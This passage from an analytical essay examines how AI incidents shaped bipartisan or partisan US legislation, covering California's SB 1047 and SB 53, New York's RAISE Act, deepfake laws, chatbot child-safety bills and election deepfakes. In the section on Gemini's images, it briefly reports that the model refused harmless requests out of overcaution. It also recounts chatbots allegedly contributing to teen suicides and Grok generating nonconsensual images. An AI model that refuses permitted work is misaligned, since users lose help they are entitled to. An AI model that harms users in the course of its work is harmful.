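Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly opposed the bill, and eight other California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto it. AI companies were divided. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* mentions major lobbying campaigns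 by the technology industry and a short documentary about the bill.

Newsom sided with the opponents and vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The two Democrats therefore disagreed about the design of the law, and an incident might not have resolved that disagreement.

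### From liability to transparency

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. The group's final report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency and incident reporting. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around those ideas, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes.

Under the resulting law, described in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that violate it.

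SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final version does not. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer for releasing a dangerous model, whereas SB 53 leaves release decisions to the company, though the state can penalize it for failing to publish or report what the law requires.

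SB 53's best-known vote is misleading because it came before Wiener added the transparency duties in July 2025. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, and all ten Republican senators voted for it, going by the names in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). At that point the bill only protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research.

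The Senate passed the expanded bill 29 to 8 when it returned in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight opponents had previously voted for SB 53. Their views may not have changed, since the September bill was substantially different.

The Assembly approved the final text 59 to 7. Based on the names listed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), 55 Democrats and 4 Republicans voted in favor, and 7 Republicans voted against. Nine other Republicans did not vote.

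| Recorded vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Assembly, August 2024 | 46 of 53 (87%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 69 points |
| SB 53 before the transparency duties, Senate, May 2025 | 27 of 27 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 points |
| SB 53, final text, Assembly, September 2025 | 55 of 55 (100%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 64 points |

The main change between SB 1047 and SB 53 was that Democrats stopped opposing one another. Support for SB 53 was clearly broader, but it rose in both parties, so the party gap in the Assembly fell by only five points. That drop is too small to mean much, because only eleven Republicans voted and a single vote moves their support rate by nine points.

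### How much did the weaker text matter?

Five Assembly members voted against SB 1047 but for SB 53. Three were Democrats (Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia) and two were Republicans (Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez). Two other Republicans, Josh Hoover and Greg Wallis, opposed both bills. Nobody who had voted for SB 1047 voted against SB 53, though the two Republicans who had supported SB 1047 were no longer in the Assembly.

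These five may not have changed position, since a legislator could consistently reject liability for releasing a model and accept a duty to publish a safety framework. Their votes are stronger evidence that Wiener wrote a bill they could accept than that they had become more worried about AI.

The companies' behavior supports the same conclusion. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53. Gizmodo reported that at least part of the technology industry was now giving Newsom "the green light". Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still opposed the bill. Its sponsor was the advocacy group Economic Security California Action, according to the Senate's analysis.

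SB 53 also had better odds of being signed than SB 1047. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and then appointed the experts whose report shaped SB 53, so Democratic legislators who voted for the new bill ran less risk of an embarrassing fight with a governor of their own party. Because the text was weaker too, the votes don't show how much each change mattered. SB 1047's history is a reason not to credit the text alone, since most of its amendments made it milder and opposition in the Senate still grew.

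Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while allowing innovation to continue, not as a response to anything that had gone wrong.

### New York's stricter bill and its near-unanimous vote

The RAISE Act is the best example of a strong bill that attracted Republicans. The version the legislature passed applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to publish a safety plan, record their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the bill also barred companies from deploying a model if that would create an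 unreasonable risk of critical harm, as the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explains.

The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1 on June 12, 2025, and the Assembly passed it the same day. Two Republican senators, Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello, cosponsored it. Republicans held 22 of the Senate's 63 seats. Even if the one opponent and the four senators who did not vote were all Republicans, the gap between the parties' support among senators who voted was at most about 6 points.

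Some of this agreement probably reflects timing. Gounardes published the final text on June 9, three days before the vote and near the end of the session, so opponents had little time to organize against that version. City & State (2025) reported "intense, last-minute lobbying by billionaire-backed tech companies", but it did not stop the bill. SB 1047 had also passed its first Senate vote almost unanimously, before the serious opposition emerged. New York's minority Republicans could also support the bill knowing that Democrats would have to answer for the result.

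In New York, much of the bargaining happened after legislators voted. MultiState predicted in the summer that the governor would face a wave of lobbying like the one over SB 1047. Hochul signed the act on December 19 after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. No roll call records that negotiation, so the 58–1 vote measures support for an earlier text and may overstate support for the final law.

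New York Republicans voted for legal duties on frontier developers more than a year before the July 2026 break-in. Later Republican support for a similar state bill would therefore not by itself show that the incident had changed anyone's position.

### Republican-led states

No Republican-led state had passed a comparable frontier AI law by March 2026, when most of that year's shorter legislative sessions were ending. Republicans in several states had tried to regulate AI, though usually more narrowly.

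The most prominent was Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights". It would have banned the use of a person's name, image or likeness without consent, required parental permission before minors used companion chatbots, and made chatbots remind users that they were not human. DeSantis accused technology companies of putting profits ahead of users' safety and warned that AI could "set off an age of darkness and deceit", according to WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026). He was also skeptical of the promised benefits of data centers. He sounded as alarmed as many Democrats, but his proposal's main provisions dealt with consumers and children and did not require developers to test frontier models.

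The proposals advanced in the Florida Senate but stalled in the House. Speaker Danny Perez, also a Republican, said he preferred to let federal regulators take the lead. When Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) appeared on March 11, two days before the session was due to end, one House bill on chatbots and minors had sat in committee for almost two months.

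In Utah, State Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill closer in subject to SB 53. It would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and child-protection plans. The legislature ended its session on March 6 without passing it or any other bill that would have regulated AI. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he supported a federal standard but that "silencing states is not the answer", and he expected the debate to resume in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill.

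Narrower laws did pass. A 2025 Texas law requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, restricts the collection of biometric identifiers and limits the use of AI to create explicit material involving children. Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, signed a bill that stops health providers from relying solely on automated systems to process claims.

### What White House pressure did

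In March 2026, states were waiting for the list of "onerous" AI laws that Trump's December order had called for, and New York and California seemed the most likely targets. Republican legislators therefore had more reason to worry about opposing their own president than about being sued. In February, the White House had told Utah legislators that it opposed Fiefia's bill.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that Republican members still wanted to regulate AI. In his view, the White House could intimidate people at "choke points", such as a governor or a speaker. Carson's organization campaigns for AI regulation, so he has an interest in describing Republican opposition as shallow. But Florida fits his description, because Perez, as speaker, could keep a bill from reaching a vote without persuading most House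 members that DeSantis was wrong.

Federal pressure most likely gave Republican leaders a respectable reason to wait, and in Utah it included direct opposition to a particular bill. This does not establish that the White House defeated the bills, because Perez and DeSantis had been feuding over other issues since early 2025, technology companies lobbied against state AI bills, and most bills fail in any session. It is also unclear why child-safety provisions did not protect the bills. Trump's order had told White House advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, yet Florida's chatbot bill stalled and Fiefia's bill failed despite its child-protection duties.

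State Rep. Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored the Texas law, was not worried about the White House and said the law fit its framework. He said red and blue states differed in the evidence they relied on. Some legislators regulate "what AI could theoretically do", he said, while Texas had prohibited particular uses that people already knew they did not want. If other Republicans share that objection, they will be hard to persuade to support frontier bills based on forecasts, and a serious real incident should weaken their resistance. If they are mainly deferring to Trump, an incident would have to change the president's position first. The failures in Florida and Utah are more consistent with deference, because children were already using chatbots and the harms were not theoretical.

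### Cooperation in the statehouses

WBHM, a public radio station in Alabama, carried a much more optimistic account a few weeks before Bloomberg Government's. It described Democrats and Republicans "coming together" on AI, with proposals to regulate it in nearly every state. DeSantis and Hochul said similar things about chatbots and children. Democrats in New York and Maine and Republicans in Oklahoma proposed temporary bans on data centers. David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, said that big tech had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments of the left and the right".

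Both accounts can be right, because WBHM counted legislators' proposals while Bloomberg Government looked at what Republican-led states were managing to pass. They also covered different subjects. WBHM's examples of agreement involve chatbots, people's likenesses, workplace decisions, prices and electricity, and none would require a frontier developer to test a model or report an incident. Bloomberg Government found that Democratic-led states had generally pursued broader AI rules, while Republicans concentrated on specific concerns such as deepfakes, biometric data and child safety.

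## Sexual deepfakes and suicides linked to chatbots

Sexual deepfakes and suicides linked to chatbots have brought Republicans and Democrats together more clearly than any other AI harms. Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes in 2025, and in April 2026 a Senate committee voted unanimously to bar minors from using companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. The parties agreed less on broader rules for children's safety online, and few of the senators involved had signed on to a bill to test frontier models.

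### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned of reports that AI-generated nude images of female students had circulated among classmates over the summer. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a parent then wrote to other parents, urging them to demand a better response, and families organized meetings. The police investigated but recovered no images, and opinion writers called for stronger legal protections. That autumn, a classmate made fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas who later campaigned for a federal law. Early in 2024, sexually explicit fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, Elon Musk's social network.

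The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Social media companies must remove such an image within 48 hours after a victim notifies them. Cruz sponsored the bill in the Senate with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led it in the House. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI 'Revenge Porn'* lists ten Republicans, eight Democrats and one independent as cosponsors of the Senate bill when it first passed in late 2024.

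The bill did not become law that year. Axios (2025) reports that Musk helped block it at the last minute. It was then part of a large year-end spending package that Musk was campaigning against, so his opposition is poor evidence that he objected to the bill itself.

The Senate passed the Take It Down Act again, unanimously, in February 2025. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee that April, Rep. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, tried to delay the law until Trump reinstated two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whom he had fired the month before. The FTC would enforce the removal rule. Soto's amendment failed by 22 votes to 28, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act* (2025), and the committee then approved the bill by 49 to 1. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, cast the only vote against it, Broadband Breakfast reports.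 The parties disagreed about enforcement, but almost every Democrat on the committee still supported the bill.

On the House floor, Democrats voted 202 to 0 for the bill and Republicans voted 207 to 2, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 28, 2025* (2025). Support differed between the parties by about one percentage point.

Some technology companies also supported the bill. Microsoft, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had signed a letter urging congressional leaders to pass it. The bill required little of companies like Microsoft, because a platform has to act only after a victim complains. Most of the opposition came from outside the industry. Encryption advocates raised privacy objections, according to Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote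 Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025). Free-speech advocates warned that a 48-hour deadline would encourage platforms to delete lawful material. Rep. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, one of the two Republicans who voted no, called the bill a "slippery slope, ripe for abuse", according to NewsNation's *Bill criminalizing deepfake revenge porn passes House, heads to Trump's desk*.

### The Grok scandal and the DEFIANCE Act

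The Take It Down Act does not let victims sue the person who made an image. The DEFIANCE Act would let them seek up to $250,000 from anyone who produced, distributed or solicited a sexual deepfake of them, or possessed one intending to distribute it. The bill would create no liability for the platforms where the images appear, according to Riverfront Times.

Democratic senators Durbin and Klobuchar and Republican senators Hawley and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina introduced the first version after the Taylor Swift images spread. The Senate passed it in 2024, but the House did not, so the sponsors had to start again in the next Congress. In the House, the lead sponsors are Ocasio-Cortez, herself a target of sexual deepfakes, and Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican.

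In January 2026, nonconsensual images of women and underage girls spread on X. Users had made them with Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into the site. The Independent credits the scandal with giving "massive steam" to the idea behind the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed by unanimous consent on January 13. Any one senator could have blocked the bill by objecting, but no Republican did, even though Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump.

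The scandal affected the timing of the bill but not its contents. According to the timeline in The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, its sponsors had introduced the bill in May 2025, almost eight months earlier, and the Senate passed it without amendment. As Kingdon's theory would predict, the incident opened a policy window for an existing bill.

The House has not voted on the bill. A week after the Senate acted, Ocasio-Cortez and Lee asked Speaker Mike Johnson for a vote, and Ocasio-Cortez said the House Judiciary Committee was holding the bill up. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that advocates including Paris Hilton were still holding press conferences on November 17 to ask for a vote. If the House does not act before this Congress ends in January, the bill will die a second time. Durbin is retiring, so a third attempt would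 also need a new lead Democrat in the Senate.

Support from people who control the legislative calendar seems to have mattered more to the fate of the two bills than the latest incident, although the earlier school and celebrity cases gave those people a reason to take up the subject. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act twice, each time soon after a scandal on X, but it hasn't become law. The Take It Down Act got through Congress in the spring of 2025 without a fresh scandal of that size. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, Cruz chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, and House Majority Leader Scalise promised it a floor vote.

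### Which incidents draw demands for legislation

Richards and colleagues offer some evidence on why deepfakes prompt calls for new laws. They studied the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database is a public collection of news reports about harms and near-harms involving AI. Its editors had tagged 163 of the reports, covering about 48 incidents, as "responses", a label meant for official acknowledgements by the companies or people responsible.

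Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that 97 percent did not fit that definition. Many instead recorded what victims, communities and legislators did after an incident. The Westfield case alone accounted for 21 of these reports.

Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the AI system made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with responses. Richards and colleagues conclude that these anonymous incidents, about 80 percent of which involved deepfakes, prompted the greatest demand for a response and for legislation. Incidents in which one known organization had both built and deployed the system made up 45 percent of the database but 33 percent of those with responses. This group includes 41 Tesla crashes.

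Their explanation is that victims of anonymous deepfakes have no one to hold accountable, and this powerlessness pushes other people to act. A crash victim can sue a car company under existing law, while parents in Westfield had no obvious defendant and no image to show the police. If this is right, people are more likely to call for legislation after an AI incident when existing law offers no remedy.

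However, the database depends on English-language news and on a few prolific volunteers, so its percentages may reflect what editors searched for. The 29 percent figure represents about 14 of only 48 incidents. The study also measures demand for legislation but doesn't record which party supplied it or whether any bill passed. The chatbot deaths are a partial counterexample, because parents knew which company to sue and still asked Congress for new rules.

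### Deaths linked to chatbots

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who later opposed the moratorium, sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. Both families alleged that a chatbot had contributed to their son's suicide. Other cases have since reached the news. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Juliana, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

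The deaths became public largely because the parents sued and then spoke to legislators. On September 16, 2025, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Hawley chairs the subcommittee, and Durbin is its senior Democrat.

Six weeks later, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. Three Democrats (Blumenthal, Warner and Chris Murphy of Connecticut) and one other Republican (Katie Britt of Alabama) signed on at the start. By December 10, the bill had seven Democratic and four Republican cosponsors, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Hawley's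 office. At least two more Democrats joined later.

One of the Republicans was Senator Mike Lee of Utah, NOTUS's example of a Republican with a positive view of AI. Lee's signature illustrates how little a member's general attitude to AI reveals about votes on a particular harm.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched. Sen. Richard Blumenthal thanked them and called the issue "a matter of life or death", according to his office. Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Unlike in the deepfake debate, companies opposed the bill, but no committee member voted with them.

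The bill went onto the Senate calendar on May 11, according to WTFVote's *GUARD Act*, but Hawley still had to press Majority Leader John Thune for a floor vote.

Other senators wrote their own chatbot bills. Republican John Curtis of Utah and Democrat Adam Schiff of California introduced one in June 2026, and Democrat Andy Kim of New Jersey and Republican Jon Husted of Ohio announced another in July. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the second would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, which is milder than Hawley's ban. The number of competing bills is evidence of an agenda effect, though it may also have made it harder to unite behind one text.

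### State laws and attorneys general

California acted before Congress with SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's legislature went further in June 2026, voting unanimously to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026).

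By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) sees a risk of moral panic and argues that legislators are copying age checks and bans that have not worked for social media. Ambrose instead recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

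Technology companies have done more than oppose the state bills. McQue found that Google was helping to write some of them while seeking wording that would exempt some of its key products. A company's support for "chatbot safety" is therefore weak evidence of agreement until the bill's definitions are settled.

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties also warned leading AI companies that they would be held accountable for harming children. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued it in October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

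Attorneys general can sue without waiting for a committee chair or a speaker, so they are harder to stop at the "choke points" that Brad Carson described. But a lawsuit applies existing law, so a Republican attorney general can sue OpenAI for misleading parents without supporting any new duty on frontier developers.

### Why the parties could agree

Legislators of both parties could name the victims, many of whom were children. This fits Gill Whitehead's prediction about harm to children. But the victims don't have to be children, since Taylor Swift and many of the women in the Grok images were adults.

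Neither party had to concede that its policies had caused a death, and Hawley and Blumenthal could both hold technology companies responsible. The obvious culprits were a company, a classmate or an anonymous user, whereas in Bisgaard's experiments on the economy the obvious culprit was the government.

The bills were also narrow, though mainly in subject. The GUARD Act includes criminal penalties and an outright ban, yet every Republican on the Judiciary Committee voted for it. Those Republicans were evidently willing to impose strict duties on AI companies when the harm was specific and the victims were children. The child-safety exception in Trump's December 2025 order also made this position easier to take.

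Some civil liberties groups object to the GUARD Act because of its severity. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that the bill has no parental consent mechanism and no appeal for users whose age a company gets wrong. EFF also considers the bill's definition of a companion so ambiguous that cautious companies might block teenagers from homework help or customer service. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports similar complaints about overly broad language. These objections do not follow party lines, and so far they have not produced a partisan vote.

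### Where agreement broke down

The 2026 dispute over children's online safety shows how quickly agreement can weaken once a bill covers more than one harm. In March, after talks with Democrats collapsed, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the KIDS Act, a package of rules for social media, games and chatbots, by a vote of 28 to 24, with every Democrat against. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reports that Democrats complained the package would stop states from passing stronger laws and lacked a duty of care.

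Committee chair Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and Frank Pallone then negotiated a new version. It set minimum federal standards that states could exceed and required companies to protect users they "know or should have known" to be minors, a stricter test than before. It did not preempt state AI laws. The House passed it on June 29 by 267 to 117 under suspension of the rules.

| Recorded vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
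|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, House, April 2025 | 202 of 202 (100%) | 207 of 209 (99%) | 1 point |
| KIDS Act, House committee, March 2026 | 0 of 24 (0%) | 28 of 28 (100%) | 100 points |
| GUARD Act, Senate committee, April 2026 | all (100%) | all (100%) | 0 points |
| KIDS Act, rewritten, House, June 2026 | 104 of 189 (55.0%) | 162 of 194 (83.5%) | 28.5 points |

The floor figures for the KIDS Act come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026* (2026), whose party counts leave out one of the 267 yes votes. The partisan gap fell by more than 70 points between the March committee vote and the June floor vote, but the two votes were taken by different bodies, and Guthrie had conceded the Democrats' main demand on state laws before the second. That change to the bill explains the smaller gap much better than any new incident does.

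The rewritten bill split Democrats almost evenly. Lieu called it "a good first step" and stressed that its preemption set a floor for state laws. Ocasio-Cortez voted no, partly because New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and 44 other attorneys general from both parties had warned in May that the KIDS Act could limit states' power to enforce stronger protections. Massie opposed it as a threat to privacy, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to making people hand over more personal information. Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) covers these reactions.

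The duty of care was the main obstacle in the Senate. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), by Blackburn and Blumenthal, would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent a list of harms. The House version would require only "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against four harms: serious threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial scams. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) notes that the House list leaves out several mental health harms that are in the Senate text. The omission matters for the chatbot cases because the parents had testified about suicide. The House package would make chatbots give minors suicide hotline details and advise a break after three hours, but it would not ban companion chatbots.

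The Senate sponsors jointly criticized the package, calling it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). Cantwell also urged House members to reject it. The dispute was therefore partly between the chambers, with a Republican and a Democrat on each side, and simply comparing the two parties would miss much of it.

Age checks raised a separate concern about privacy. Companies need some idea of which users are children to treat them differently, but checking ages may require every user to reveal more about themselves. The House bill required age verification only for pornography sites and explicitly did not require it elsewhere. Privacy advocates still feared that companies would check everyone's age to avoid liability.

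Preemption then connected the children's bills to the larger fight over AI. Blackburn was working with the White House on a package that combined KOSA, protections against unauthorized digital replicas and preemption of some state AI laws. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that Trump met Blackburn and Cruz on July 20 but did not endorse the package. A Democrat who had supported KOSA in 2024, when the Senate passed it 91 to 3 as part of a larger package, could now oppose it because it was combined with preemption.

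The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). It advanced four child safety bills that day, whose subjects included chatbots. Each chamber thus had a bipartisan majority, but for different texts. By November, advocates were looking to the annual defense bill, to which senators had added a Hawley–Durbin measure letting victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it.

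### Did the coalition extend to frontier models?

The best available comparison is with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Hawley and Blumenthal that would require developers to put advanced AI systems through a federal evaluation program before deployment. If concern about children had made senators more willing to regulate AI in general, many of the same senators should appear as sponsors of both kinds of bill.

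| Senate bill | Democrats, including sponsors | Republicans, including sponsors | Of these, also on the evaluation bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, 2024 version | 9 | 11 | Blumenthal, Blackburn |
| GUARD Act | at least 9 | at least 5 | Blumenthal, Hawley |
| Evaluation bill, by June 2026 | 1 | 2 | – |

Only Blumenthal and Blackburn had cosponsored Hawley's evaluation bill, according to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker. None of the four Republicans known to have joined Hawley on the GUARD Act had cosponsored it, and Blackburn was the only one of the 11 Republicans behind the first Take It Down Act who had. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows that one of the 28 members of the Senate Commerce Committee, which is responsible for the evaluation bill, had cosponsored it. Cruz, who chairs the committee and wrote the Take It Down Act, had not.

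There are more signs of senators moving from work on one harm to children to work on another. Curtis and Schiff both cosponsored the Take It Down Act in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's list. They then wrote a chatbot bill together in 2026. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, signed on to both the Take It Down Act and the GUARD Act. Working on deepfakes may have made these senators more willing to work on chatbots, or they may have cared about children's online safety all along.

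Blackburn is the closest example of carryover. She had supported the bills on deepfakes and children's safety for years before she signed on to the evaluation bill on March 19, 2026. But she did so one day after releasing her own draft framework for AI, so her wider negotiations over federal rules may explain the decision better than any child's death.

Cosponsor lists can understate support, because a senator may prefer a different bill. Warner cosponsored the GUARD Act but not the evaluation bill, and he introduced his own bill to test frontier models before deployment. This undercount matters less for comparing the parties, since Warner is a Democrat and most of the resistance to requirements on frontier AI has come from Republicans. Before July 2026, the Republican senators who had sponsored or cosponsored both a child-safety bill and the evaluation bill were Blackburn and Hawley, who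 wrote the evaluation bill.

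## Incidents that became party quarrels: biased images, election deepfakes and the Minab strike

In the chatbot and sexual deepfake cases, neither party had to defend its own side. In other AI incidents, legislators associated the culprit or the victim with one party. If Bisgaard's findings on economic news apply to AI, these incidents are the most likely to end in absorption. Google's Gemini images fit that prediction well. Election deepfakes fit it only partly, and a defense bill written during the Iran war is the best evidence against it.

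### Gemini's images and the meaning of "safety"

In February 2024, people asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of popes, Vikings, the American founders and German soldiers in 1943, and got racially diverse groups. The first reaction was mostly ridicule. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

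This was a safeguard that misfired. To keep a model from producing stereotypes, developers train it on preferred answers and add instructions that users don't see. They use much the same methods to keep it from helping someone build a weapon. Companies often described both kinds of work as "safety" or "responsible AI", so someone who distrusted Google's judgment about race had some reason to distrust the rest of its safety work.

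Many Republicans were already concerned about censorship when the Gemini images appeared in February 2024. In December 2023, Trump had promised at a campaign event in Iowa to cancel President Biden's AI order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. House Republicans were also investigating whether federal officials had pressed social media companies to delete posts. Rep. Jim Jordan of Ohio, who led that inquiry as chair of the Judiciary Committee, extended it to Gemini after the images spread. In March 2025 he asked 16 technology companies whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor AI.

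After Trump returned to office, his officials made the link between safety and censorship explicit. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and in the same speech mocked an image generator for making George Washington black. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that others had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The renamed center kept a good part of the institute's work, including testing models for hacking and biological risks.

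On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example is the altered popes, founders and Vikings, though it doesn't name Google. The order lets federal agencies buy a language model only if it meets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged AI companies to resist the order and called it unconstitutional.

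The order sets conditions for government purchases and places no duty on models sold to the public. Trump wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he used the complaint about bias, which had arisen from an AI developer's failure, to argue against regulating developers. He wrote that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

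This is absorption, but mostly on one side, because few Democrats drew any lesson from Gemini. It also did not reach the whole Republican Party. New York's Republican senators voted for the RAISE Act more than a year after the images appeared, and Hawley introduced his bill for mandatory federal evaluations about two months after the "woke AI" order. Trump made his promise in Iowa before the images appeared, so they are better understood as a vivid example for an existing argument than as its cause.

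### Two election deepfakes

On January 21, 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI copy of Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's Democratic challenger Dean Phillips, arranged the calls. Phillips's campaign condemned them. Because Biden and Kramer both came from the Democratic side, Republicans had nobody to defend.

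Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that a 1991 law on robocalls already covered AI-generated voices. By the end of 2025, more than two dozen states, including Republican-led Texas, Florida and Utah, had laws that restricted political deepfakes or required labels on them. Texas had passed its law in 2019, so the robocall did not prompt all of these laws.

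In July 2024 a conservative YouTuber, Christopher Kohls, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labeled it a parody. Musk, who was supporting Trump, reposted it without the label. Newsom answered that such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills on deceptive election content. One barred people from distributing such content near an election, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Legislators had introduced both bills the previous winter, months before the video appeared.

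Kohls sued the day Newsom signed them. Musk's company X and the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, also sued. Judge John Mendez, an appointee of President George W. Bush, blocked most of the first law in October 2024. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, finding that the first violated the right to free speech and that Section 230 overrode the second.

The quarrel began only when the video's maker and its target were on opposite sides, which suggests that party-tied blame divides people. But the legal responses to the two cases were also very different, and that may also explain the quarrel. The FCC had applied an old rule on unwanted phone calls, while California tried to restrict political speech in general, including parody. A judge could have raised the same objections if a Democrat had mocked Trump.

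The FCC's record suggests that the breadth of a rule affects partisan division separately from who is to blame. In July 2024 the commissioners split 3 to 2 along party lines over a proposal that television and radio stations disclose the use of AI in political advertisements. They had ruled unanimously on robocalls five months earlier, and no new culprit had emerged to divide them. The approaching election may also have contributed to the split.

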